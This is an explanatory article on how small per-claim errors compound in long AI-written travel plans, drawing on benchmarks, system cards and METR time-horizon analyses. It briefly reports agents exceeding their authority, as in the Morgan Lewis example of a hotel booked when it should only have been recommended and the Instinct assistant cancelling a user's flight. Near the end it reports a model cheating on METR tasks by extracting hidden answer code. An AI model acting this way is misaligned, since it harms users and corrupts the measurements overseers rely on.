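# Error accumulation in long multi-part plans generated by AI assistants

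## What an AI-written plan contains and how it fails

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write travel itineraries, work schedules and other multi-step plans on request. These plans consist of factual statements, such as that a train leaves at 09:14, a museum opens at ten, or a hotel has a room free on Friday. The person following the plan relies on nearly all of them, so one mistake can make the rest of the plan unworkable. Error accumulation means that a small chance of error in each part becomes a large chance of failure for the whole. Most measurements of it come from travel planning, because a program can check a finished itinerary against a timetable and a price list.

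Some assistants now make the bookings as well. Dent (2026), in *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*, reported that the company's assistant can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants. An assistant like this can therefore charge a credit card for a mistaken item in a plan before anyone has read it.

### A four-day trip with 40 critical claims

Suppose two friends ask an assistant to plan a four-day trip to Vienna, Thursday to Sunday, for no more than €1,600 in total. They list eight sights they must see, including the abbey at Melk, about an hour away by train, and they want to go to the opera on Saturday evening. The assistant returns two pages of text.

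A *claim* is any statement in those pages that can be true or false. Many claims hardly matter, such as that a café near the hotel has good cake. A *critical claim* is one that makes the plan unusable if it is false, and the Vienna plan has 40 of them.

| Type | Number | What the claims state |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 6 | Each of the two flights runs that day, leaves at the stated time from the stated airport, and has two seats left |
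| Hotel | 3 | The hotel stands at the stated address, has a room for all three nights, and has someone at reception when the friends arrive |
| Opening hours | 10 | Eight sights and two restaurants are open on the day and at the hour planned |
| Transfers | 9 | Each train, tram or walk is possible at the stated time and takes no longer than stated; one is the last train back from Melk |
| Tickets | 6 | Seats or timed entries are still on sale for the opera and five of the sights |
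| Prices | 6 | Flights, hotel, opera, entry fees, local transport and meals cost no more than the plan allows |

The Vienna trip is imaginary and forty is a round number, but it isn't inflated. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a set of test tasks for AI planners, includes a sample itinerary for three people spending two days in Nanjing. It has 28 timed entries, including two trains, ten transfers within the city, five sights and three meals. Counting each departure, price, distance and opening time separately gives more than fifty claims, for a trip half as long as the Vienna one. One entry has the party checking in to its hotel at 07:56, a time that a careful traveller would want to confirm with the hotel.

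Which claims are critical depends on the traveller. The six prices are critical here because the friends' budget leaves almost nothing over. If they had another €500, most of those prices would no longer be critical. Nor would the opening hours of a sight that nobody had insisted on.

A *constraint* is a condition that the plan has to meet. The friends set some constraints, such as the €1,600 limit, while others come from outside, such as the abbey's closing time. Constraints also differ in how much of the plan a checker has to look at. A *local constraint* concerns one item. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a traveller who wants a three-star hotel with a washing machine, which a checker can confirm from the hotel's listing alone. A *global constraint* depends on several items together. In *DeepPlanning* these fall under time (visits must not overlap and must last long enough), space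 (the traveller must be able to get from each place to the next) and budget.

Global constraints can link days that seem unrelated. TravelPlanner, an older and widely used benchmark, applies 13 constraints and passes a plan only if it meets all of them. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) attributes much of the benchmark's difficulty to constraints that span several days, such as a shared budget and a ban on repeats, because an early choice can leave no workable option later. For example, an expensive hotel on Thursday can make Sunday unaffordable, a problem that can't be seen from Thursday's schedule alone.

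A *feasible plan* is one that the travellers can carry out as written and that meets every constraint. A plan can contain forty true claims and still not be feasible. For example, it may correctly list Saturday's train from Melk as reaching Vienna at 19:10 and the opera as beginning at 19:00, but the friends would miss the start of the opera.

### Planning from memory and planning with tools

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. On its own, it writes an itinerary by adding one likely piece after another to the request until the itinerary is complete. No step involves checking a timetable. If the training text repeated a museum's opening hours many times, the model will usually produce the right ones. If the hours appeared rarely or in conflicting versions, the model can still produce an opening time, which will look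 the same to the reader as a well-supported one. The training text also ends at some date, so the model can miss later changes to the hours.

An *agent* is a language model that acts through tools. Instead of writing the next line of the itinerary, the model can request information, such as all trains from Hefei to Nanjing on a given day. Ordinary software runs the request against a database and adds the answer to the text the model continues from. The agents in *DeepPlanning* have nine such tools for travel, covering trains, flights, hotels and so on. The highest-scoring agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, made about 224 requests per trip.

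Tools prevent some errors but not others. AFAR's *If You're Using AI to Plan Your Travel* describes how Catherine Jackson Moynihan asked ChatGPT for a campervan route from North Carolina to Minnesota with under six hours of driving a day. The route went straight across Lake Michigan. She then tried Gemini, which draws on Google Maps, and its route went around the lake but included a day with too much driving. The map supplied the geography, but keeping to her daily limit was a separate task, which the model still got wrong.

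Agents also make errors when gathering and recording information. Zhang and colleagues sorted the errors in failed runs by an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5. In some runs, the agent never looked up a travel time. In others, it retrieved the right fact but wrote down a different one, such as ¥150 for a price of ¥100. *Behavior2Trip* (2026) reports a hand inspection of 180 runs, in which some agents sent a malformed request, ignored the error message and repeated the mistake until the run crashed. Companies can also block agents. United Airlines has banned AI agents from booking flights for customers, as Stoltz (2026) reported in *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents*, so travellers may have to complete the last step of an otherwise sound plan themselves.

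### Five kinds of failure

An AI-written plan can include an invented place. Two tourists in Peru showed a local guide, Miguel Angel Gongora Meza, their planned walk to the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay", which does not exist. He told the BBC that the name combines two places unrelated to the description. The tourists had already paid nearly $160 for a ride to a rural road, in mountains where a lost walker may be at 4,000 metres with no phone signal. ZME Science's *Why trusting AI to plan your vacation could be a total disaster* retells the BBC's 2025 interviews.

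Invented details can also enter a plan from outside the model. *How an AI-generated travel website sent tourists to a non-existent hot spring* (Saueurs, 2026) describes an article on a Tasmanian tour operator's website that recommended Weldborough Hot Springs. Weldborough has never had hot springs. A marketing contractor had used AI to write the operator's posts. A publican there met a group of 24 drivers who had made a detour to bathe. An assistant that searched the web while the article was up could have found it on a real company's site and taken it as confirmation that the springs existed.

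An AI-written plan can fail because it contains an outdated fact. Dana Yao and a companion used ChatGPT to plan a sunset hike up Mount Misen, on the Japanese island of Miyajima. ChatGPT gave 17:30 as the time of the last ropeway down, but the ropeway had already closed when they came to leave, and they were stuck at the top in the dark. The time was probably correct once, although press accounts treat it as a fabrication. An old leaflet that is still online, in French as Visit Miyajima Japan's *Se rendre à Miyajima* and in English as Directo Japon's *Access to Miyajima*, gives 17:30 as the final return for most of the year. The operator's current page, Miyajima Ropeway's *Hours, Fares & Facilities*, gives 16:30. Neither document shows which hours applied on the day of the hike.

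Uneven press coverage makes this kind of error likely. AFAR gives the example of Golden Poppy, a Paris restaurant that was widely covered when it opened in 2023. It closed in June 2024, and much less has been written about the restaurant that replaced it. ChatGPT continued to describe Golden Poppy as open.

**Two correct items may not fit together.** *AI Concierge Services* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, gives a hypothetical example. A traveller asks for a seafront hotel in Naples, and the assistant books a non-refundable one in Naples, Florida, and a flight to Rome. The hotel and the flight both exist, so only someone who compares the two confirmations will notice the error. The Melk train and the Vienna opera fail in the same way. Similar mix-ups may be more common than invented facts. *TripTailor* (2025), which compared AI-written itineraries with real ones, found that reasoning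 models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) occasionally made up travel details. Their most frequent error was confusing details, such as misapplying transport arrangements or listing a hotel in place of an attraction.

An AI-written plan can miss part of the request. ZME Science mentions an Alaska itinerary that left out a helicopter ride the traveller had called non-negotiable. An agent in *PIVOT* (2026), a paper on repairing agents' plans, had to arrange four days in Shanghai with a birthday meal at a restaurant and a flight home landing between 14:00 and 18:00. It planned three days, chose a flight that landed at 21:40 and left out the birthday meal. Every claim in such a plan can be true, so checking the facts won't expose the fault, which only shows when someone rereads the request.

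**A correct plan can be carried out wrongly**, but only where an agent acts for the user. *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) labels one form of this error, in which the agent's written reasoning settles on place A but its next action searches for place B. Morgan Lewis gives another example, in which an assistant books a hotel it should only have recommended. According to Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026), an assistant called Instinct cancelled a user's flight in the middle of a query. This account comes from a minor outlet and deserves some caution, but the type of error is plausible, and a more careful itinerary would not have prevented it.

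Real failures often mix these kinds, because one error sets off the next. Another trip in *PIVOT* was two days in Shaoxing, with a train from Hangzhou between six and seven in the morning. The agent's search returned a truncated list with a single train, at 16:30, but the agent put a 06:40 train in the plan that wasn't in the results. According to *PIVOT*'s diagnosis, this invented train squeezed the first day into an impossible timetable, in which the travellers reached a scenic area at 17:35, after it had closed at 17:00. Someone who checked only the opening hours would have found the late arrival but not the invented train that caused it.

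### Errors that end a plan and errors that spoil it

A plan tolerates less error than most writing because each step puts the traveller where the next step has to begin. A reader who finds a wrong date in an essay on the history of Vienna can skip the sentence and still use the rest. The friends on the platform at Melk can't skip the error in their plan, because there is no train until morning and their hotel and flight home are both in Vienna. A step that ends near the right place still fails. *Seeking Value* (Mills, 2026) quotes Andrew Jordan of the booking-software company Travelport as saying that an assistant asked for New York "can't drop you in Philly and say, well, we're close".

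The clearest fatal errors come early in a plan and block every later step. Mark Pollard, an Australian marketing strategist, relied on ChatGPT's answer that he needed no visa for Chile. According to the OECD's *ChatGPT visa error strands Australian author at airport* (2025), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, he got no further than the airport and missed his conference. Any other arrangements he had made in Chile would have been useless to him, even if they were correct.

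Other errors only make a trip worse. In *TripTailor*, consecutive stops in the AI-written itineraries are on average more than 17 kilometres apart in a straight line, compared with 7.3 in the real ones. Travellers who follow the AI-written itineraries spend more of the day in transit but still see what they came for. The chatbot Perplexity described one walk to AFAR's writer as short, but it was 38 minutes along a busy highway.

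An infeasible plan does not always ruin a trip. ZME Science also reports that Jay Stevens, who runs a travel company, tried a ChatGPT plan for a ski trip in Japan. The bus times were wrong, and he waited in the snow until he gave up and took a taxi. His plan was infeasible by the definition above, since he could not carry it out as written, but the error did not ruin his evening. A count of infeasible plans is therefore higher than a count of ruined trips. The gap depends on how easily the traveller can improvise, which is possible with a missed bus but not with a missing visa.

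The strict definition is still the right measure because it does not depend on luck, such as meeting a stranger with a car. *DeepPlanning* applies it in its toughest score, which counts a plan as wrong if it exceeds the budget or books two things for the same hour, however good the rest may be. The Vienna plan can fail that standard in forty places, and it can also fail if its claims are true but don't fit together, so even a low error rate for each claim leaves some doubt about the whole plan.

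## How small error rates multiply across a plan

The *per-claim error rate* is the share of individual claims that are wrong, and the *plan success rate* is the share of whole plans with no fatal error. The simplest way to calculate the second from the first is to multiply. Suppose that every critical claim in the Vienna plan has the same probability p of being right, and that an error in one claim doesn't change the chance of an error in another. A share p of all plans get the first claim right. Of those, a share p also get the second right, so p × p of all plans get both right. Each further claim multiplies the result by p again, so a plan with n critical claims succeeds with probability pⁿ.

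The Vienna plan has 40 critical claims. If the assistant is right on each claim 98% of the time, the plan succeeds with probability 0.98⁴⁰, or 45%. At 99% the figure is 67%, and at 99.9% it is 96%. For 19 plans in 20 to succeed, its accuracy on each claim has to be the fortieth root of 0.95, or about 99.87%, which allows about one wrong claim in 780.

When errors are very rare, the chance that a plan fails is roughly the number of claims times the error rate. Forty claims at 0.1% each give 4%, which matches the exact result. At higher error rates, this estimate is too high. At 2% it gives 80%, but only 55% of plans fail, because the estimate counts a plan with two or three errors as two or three failures.

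### How many claims a plan can hold

The *horizon length* is the number of claims at which the chance of having made no error falls to a chosen level s. It follows from the product rule. Setting pᴴ = s and taking logarithms of both sides gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), so

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) states this as Proposition 1. The paper studies how many steps a language model can carry out without a mistake, and usually sets s, the required chance of success, at 50%. That is too low for planning a holiday. If each claim is 99% likely to be correct, a plan can contain about 69 claims before its chance of being error-free falls to 50%, but only about five if the traveller wants a 95% chance.

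| Accuracy per claim | Claims at 50% odds | Claims at 95% odds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | fewer than 1 |
| 98% | 34 | 2 to 3 |
| 99% | 69 | 5 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 51 |

The 50% horizon is about 13.5 times the 95% horizon whatever the assistant's accuracy, because that is the ratio of ln(0.5) to ln(0.95). An assistant therefore needs a 50% horizon of about 540 claims to write 40-claim plans that succeed 95% of the time.

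The table also shows that the horizon climbs steeply as accuracy nears 100%. For p close to 1, ln(p) is almost equal to −(1 − p), so the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, and halving the error rate doubles the horizon. The same gain in accuracy adds far more to the horizon when accuracy is already high. Going from 90% to 90.1% adds less than a tenth of a claim, going from 99% to 99.1% adds about eight claims, and going from 99.8% to 99.9% adds about 350. Sinha and colleagues derive a gain in horizon per unit of accuracy of about 0.69 / (1 − p)², which quadruples each time the error rate halves.

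Tests made of short questions can make progress look slower than it is. Successive models might score 98%, 99% and 99.5% on such a test, so the gains seem to be shrinking. But if those scores are each model's accuracy per step and errors are independent, the number of steps a model has about a 50% chance of completing without an error rises from 34 to 69 to 138. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had found that the length of software task that leading models complete half the time was doubling about every seven months. Under the same assumptions, that growth needs only smaller and smaller gains in accuracy per step.

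### LeCun's argument against language models

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, drew a much gloomier conclusion from the same arithmetic: language models that write one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time could not become reliable over long answers without a major redesign. He assumed that each new token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of acceptable answers, and that nothing later brings it back. An answer of n tokens is then acceptable with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows.

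Sinha and colleagues make two assumptions that they describe as similar to his. They assume that accuracy is the same at every step and independent of the other steps, and that the model never corrects itself, so a single error means failure.

The algebra is correct, but how much it proves depends on the size of e, which the formula doesn't specify. At an error rate of 1% per token, a 1,000-token answer would be acceptable about once in 23,000 attempts. At one error in 100,000 tokens, it would be acceptable 99% of the time. To show that long answers must fail, one would therefore have to explain why e can't keep falling, and exponential decay doesn't explain that. Tokens are also an awkward unit for counting errors, because most tokens in an itinerary are words like "then" and "the", where a mistake would rarely affect the trip, and a model that starts a sentence badly can often still finish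 it correctly.

The argument that small error rates multiply fits a finished plan better than a text in progress. A false critical claim makes the plan unusable by definition, and errors in a printed itinerary stay there. An agent that is still working can recover from some of its errors, and error rates also change with the length of a task. For a finished plan, the doubtful assumption is that errors occur independently of one another.

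### Bounds that hold without independence

However the errors are related, the plan success rate can't be lower than 1 minus the sum of the critical claims' error rates, or higher than 1 minus the largest of them. For example, if 1,000 plans have 40 critical claims each, and each of the 40 is wrong in exactly ten plans, there are 400 wrong claims. In the worst case, every wrong claim falls in a different plan, so 400 plans fail and 60% succeed. In the best case, all 400 fall in the same ten plans, and 99% succeed.

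If 40 claims each have a 1% error rate, the chance that all of them are correct is between 60% and 99%. The product rule gives 67%, which could be up to seven percentage points too high or up to 32 too low. The range widens as errors become more common, and at 2% per claim it runs from 20% to 98%.

The chance that the whole plan is correct would fall below the product rule's estimate only if a mistake in one claim made mistakes in the others less likely. It is hard to think of a natural reason for this in a travel plan, but errors can easily share a cause. If the assistant overlooks that the friends' Thursday is a public holiday, it may get the museum's hours, the tram times and the restaurant wrong. If it reads last year's timetable, any of the train times could be wrong.

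### Easy trips and hard trips

Some destinations are also harder than others because the model's training text contains little about them. Suppose half of all trips have an error rate of 0.1% per claim and the other half 3.9%, for an average of 2%. If errors are independent within each trip, 96% of the easy trips and 20% of the hard ones succeed, so the overall plan success rate is 58%. If every trip had a 2% error rate, the success rate would be 45%.

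Both cases average 0.8 wrong claims per plan, but in the mixed case nearly all of them are in the hard trips, and many fall in plans that another error has already ruined. Mathematically, the curve p⁴⁰ bends upwards, so the average of its values at two points is higher than its value at their midpoint.

The higher average doesn't help someone planning a hard trip. The 58% success rate in the example averages two groups of equal size, one with a 96% chance of success and the other with a 20% chance. This also makes inferring the error rate per claim from the share of successful plans unreliable. A researcher who saw 58% of plans succeed and applied the product rule would infer an error rate of about 1.3% per claim, when the true average is 2%.

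### A few risky claims

Claims within one plan also differ in how likely they are to be right. A large hotel's address is almost certain to be correct, but a claim that the opera still has two seats on Saturday is much less certain, because availability can change within the hour. If the claims are independent, the plan success rate is the product of their accuracies, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, and the lowest accuracies largely determine the result.

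Suppose 36 claims in the Vienna plan have an error rate of 0.1% and the other four have a rate of 19.1%: the opera seats, the last train from Melk and the opening hours of the two restaurants. The average over all 40 is again 2%, but the plan now succeeds only 41% of the time. For the same average error rate, uneven rates among the claims in one plan always lower its chance of success, while uneven rates between trips raise the overall success rate.

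The loss of four points matters less than which claims the friends check. If they phone to confirm the four risky claims and bring their error rates down to 0.1% as well, the plan succeeds 96% of the time. If they instead remove every error from the 36 safe claims, the success rate rises only to 43%. The hard part is identifying the risky claims.

### Claim errors and response errors in OpenAI's system cards

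Testing the product rule on real answers requires the share of claims that are wrong and the share of responses that contain an error, both measured on the same set of responses. OpenAI has published both figures in some of its system cards, the documents on testing and safety that accompany new models. *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the August 2025 card for GPT-5, also gives the average number of correct claims per response. That number and the share of wrong claims are enough to calculate the average total number of claims per response, and then the product rule's prediction.

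| Model | Wrong claims | Claims per response (calculated) | Responses with any error, by the product rule | Responses with a major error, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 7.5 | 29% | 4.8% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 6.5 | 48% | 11.6% |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 8.8 | 70% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 7.8 | 66% | 20.6% |

The measured figures are three to six times lower than the predictions. Part of the reason must be that OpenAI counted only responses with a *major* wrong claim. The gpt-5-thinking responses contain about 0.34 wrong claims each on average. If the 4.8% of responses counted as faulty contained all the wrong claims, about seven of the seven or eight claims in each would be wrong, which is hard to believe. Most of the wrong claims were probably minor ones in responses that OpenAI didn't count.

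Clustering may also explain some of the gap, but these numbers don't show how much is due to clustering and how much to leaving out minor errors. Even if errors were independent, the measured rates would be as expected if between one in seven and one in four wrong claims were major, which is plausible. For gpt-5-thinking, that would mean a major error in about 0.65% of claims. If we treat major errors as a reasonable proxy for false critical claims, a 40-claim plan would succeed 77% of the time at that rate. This is a rough estimate because the chart covers ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and probably few of those are itineraries.

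OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) supports a different conclusion for GPT-5.2, using the same two measures and a language model with web access as the grader. With browsing, GPT-5.2 Thinking had an error rate below 1% in each of five subject areas, which included law, finance and news but not travel. Aigazine, a secondary source, gives the overall rates as 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of responses. When OpenAI announced the model, it explained that the rate per claim is much lower because most responses contain several claims. Under the product rule, an error rate of 0.8% per claim gives 5.8% per response if each response contains about 7.4 claims, which is close to the counts in the earlier chart.

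That match supports the rule only if nearly every wrong claim was major, which the earlier chart makes unlikely. The figures for the older model, gpt-5-thinking, are also inconsistent. The August chart gives it 4.5% wrong claims and 4.8% faulty responses, while Aigazine gives 1.1% and 7.3% in the December comparison, so the rate of wrong claims fell while the rate of faulty responses rose. The prompts, grader, answer length or model version may have changed between the two tests, so comparing rates from different cards is a poor way to test the rule.

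A cleaner test would count every error in both measures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to ChatGPT, does this on three sets of prompts chosen because errors are likely or serious: conversations heavy with facts, conversations in which users had flagged a mistake, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol had roughly 60% lower factual error rates than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three. Cutting the per-claim error rate by 60%, from 2% to 0.8%, would raise the Vienna plan's chance of success from 45% to 73%. The failure rate would fall only by about half, because many plans that avoided one error would still contain another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, gives an error rate for whole responses but not for claims, so it can't be used to test the rule.

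### Repeats and variants in Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on whether errors are independent. Its benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that have different names, wording or layout. Eighteen models each answered every question six times, without tools.

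The strictest score is the probability that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each of the four questions in a family four times. Even a small lapse lowers this score sharply. A model with 23 correct answers out of 24, six per question, scores only a third for that family, because only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four of the six answers to the affected question leave out the wrong one.

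The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% on the strict score. Differences between models were also larger on the strict score. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the strict score.

These results allow two tests of the product rule. The first treats all 16 answers as independent and raises the single-try accuracy to the sixteenth power. The second starts from the measured chance of getting one question right four times in a row and assumes independence only between the four questions of a family.

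| Model | Single try | 16 independent answers | Four independent questions | Strict score, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 90% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 77% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 59% | 63.0% |

The first prediction is far too low because repeated answers to the same question are closely related. GPT-6.2 Astra answered a question correctly on one try 97.8% of the time and on four tries in a row 97.5% of the time. It could usually either answer a question or not, so asking again added few new failures. The second prediction is nearly right. Kelly and colleagues found that the strict score exceeded it by only 1.9 to 7.8 points for the twelve best models. A model that failed one question was only slightly more likely than usual to fail a related question in the same family.

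An itinerary is more like the second case, since its 40 critical claims are 40 different questions, each answered once. This supports using the product rule as a first estimate. But unlike the four versions of a counting puzzle, the claims in an itinerary share a date, a city and often a source, so errors in a real plan may cluster more than they did here.

The 86% figure is a poor guide to travel plans, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, and because misread images account for 73% of the wrong answers. People are also unreliable on such questions. Individuals working without a calculator or a search engine got 90.8% of the original questions right.

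The failures were also concentrated in particular questions. In 122 of the 136 families, at least two models each made an error, and in 83 of those families a single question accounted for at least half of the wrong answers. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while few failed the other three questions. Models from different companies thus often fail the same questions, so a traveller who checks a doubtful answer with a second assistant may well get the same wrong answer.

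## How the chance of error changes as a plan gets longer

The product rule gives every claim the same chance of being wrong, whether it comes first in a plan or fortieth. If an assistant becomes less accurate as it works, long plans fail more often than the rule predicts, and the Sunday plans for the Vienna trip need closer checking than the Thursday plans. Researchers have studied whether accuracy changes in this way using controlled tasks, where they can count every mistake, and large collections of software tasks, where they know only whether an agent succeeded.

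### A running sum with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues built a task in which length is almost the only difficulty. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, it gets one word and has to look up the number, add it to the running total and reply with the new total. The model gets the knowledge it needs from the dictionary and the plan from the sequence of words, so it only has to carry the plan out.

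The main test used open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models had to answer without first writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If a model's accuracy were the same on every turn, it would have to be about 95.5% for half the runs to contain a mistake by turn 15, which is well below the near-perfect accuracy on the first step.

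The models' accuracy fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. The decline therefore came from the models making new mistakes at a higher rate, not from one early mistake carried through the later sums.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

This decline could come from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at turn 1, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*.

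Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, got worse as the number of planted errors increased, although they were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct. A likely reason is that language models learn to continue a text in the most probable way, and the most probable continuation of a page of arithmetic mistakes is more mistakes.

Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct answers during training weakens the tendency to continue a pattern. The setup also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approached each turn afresh.

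Hiding all but the latest turns helped a model that doesn't reason before answering. This works for a running sum because the next total depends only on the previous one. It would work badly for the Vienna trip, because the assistant can't plan Sunday within the budget without knowing Thursday's spending. In a test of majority voting, Gemma3-12B answered each turn several times and the most common answer was used. This was only marginally better than a single answer, even though it used as much text as written reasoning would have taken.

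Agents on less artificial tasks also seem to repeat their mistakes. Sinha and colleagues searched failed runs that other researchers had annotated for cases where an agent kept building on an earlier error. They found this pattern in roughly 48% of failures in ALFWorld (household chores in a text game), 33% in WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 20% in GAIA (questions for a general assistant). These percentages rest on subjective judgements, and they can't show how much an early error raises the risk of a later one because they leave out successful runs.

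### How many steps fit in one answer

Another experiment measured the longest list of words a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time when given all the words at once. Without written reasoning, even the largest models tested failed beyond about six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

If GPT-5's accuracy was the same at every step, its score implies about one mistake in 9,800 steps. At that rate, a plan with 40 critical claims would succeed 99.6% of the time. Real itineraries succeed far less often, which suggests that the main difficulty is finding true facts and fitting them together, rather than losing count.

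All these models date from 2025. Since then, the longest of the software tasks described below that leading models can handle have grown from a few hours to about a working week, so current models would probably manage much longer sums.

### From a constant hazard rate to a falling one

METR's software tasks provide broader but less direct evidence. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the time a human expert needs to complete it. METR fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures, and the agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The horizon measures how hard a task the agent can do rather than how long the agent works, since agents often finish several times faster than a person.

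The *hazard rate* is the chance of a fatal error at the next step, given that none has occurred so far. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (May 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent's hazard rate is roughly constant for each minute the work would take a human, and compared this to radioactive decay. If the rate is constant, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work, by the product rule applied to minutes instead of claims.

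With a constant hazard rate, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time, and the length for 99% success is about a seventieth. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on 59-minute tasks and 80% of the time on 15-minute ones. That ratio is a quarter, which Ord considered close enough to a third given the noise in the data. A constant rate fitted the human testers' results less well. About half of them succeeded at tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant rate predicts 6% at 12 hours, but more than 20% succeeded.

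Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long patients or machine parts survive. It gives the chance of success on a task of length t as

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ).

The scale λ stretches or shrinks the curve. The shape k determines how the hazard changes with t, since the hazard is proportional to tᵏ⁻¹. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. If k is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a car part that wears out, and if k is below 1, it falls.

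Hamilton found a k below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for humans. With a k of 0.6, the hazard falls by about a quarter each time the task length doubles. An agent with a 50% chance of succeeding at a ten-hour task would then have a 35% chance at a twenty-hour task, compared with 25% under Ord's original proposal. A human with the same chance at ten hours would have a 41% chance at twenty. Newer models had a lower hazard throughout, but their k did not improve.

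Ord accepted the result in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because k was significantly below 1 for every model. He puts the typical value at about 0.6. A better fit alone would not have been enough evidence, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. Hamilton was more cautious because the analysis estimates two related parameters from limited data.

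### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

METR instead uses a log-logistic curve, in which the hazard can also fall. Hamilton compared it with the Weibull curve on 14 language models, and each curve fitted better for seven of them. The choice matters a great deal for plans that have to be right, because according to Ord, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the log-logistic curve does.

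The Weibull and log-logistic curves agree on tasks that agents sometimes complete and sometimes fail, which provide most of the information. They differ on very short tasks, where failures are rare. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of failing a very short task of length t is about 0.69 × (t/T)ᵏ under the Weibull curve and about (t/T)ᵝ under the log-logistic curve, where k and β set the steepness. If the two curves are equally steep at T, β is about 1.39 times k, so the log-logistic failure rate shrinks faster as tasks get shorter.

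The table applies these formulas to an imaginary agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 20-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.2 hours | 9 minutes | 25% |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.83 | 1.9 hours | 2.4 minutes | 36% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1.5 hours | 31 seconds | 35% |

The log-logistic and Weibull curves differ here by a factor of about five at the 99% level. The gap widens as k falls, and curves fitted to real data match less closely in the middle, so Ord's factor of twenty is specific to the fits he compared.

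On a 2.4-minute task, the log-logistic curve in the table predicts that the agent fails 1% of the time, and the Weibull curve predicts 2.5%. Telling these predictions apart would take several hundred independent tasks of about that length. METR's suite had about 230 tasks in all, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours. METR says it doesn't publish a 99% horizon partly because doing so would require many more short tasks, and partly because a few broken tasks could distort the result.

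Rare failures on easy tasks also affect the main time-horizon estimates. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) counted every Claude Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes as a success. This could only improve the model's record, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve was no longer fitted to the rare failures. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

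A traveller who wants 99% odds of catching the last train from Melk needs the part of the curve that is least certain.

### METR's latest time horizons

Horizons have grown so fast that METR has struggled to measure them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6's estimated horizon as 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR began warning that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating by the model, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

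In November METR added much longer tasks in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Results were weaker where the work called for judgement. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

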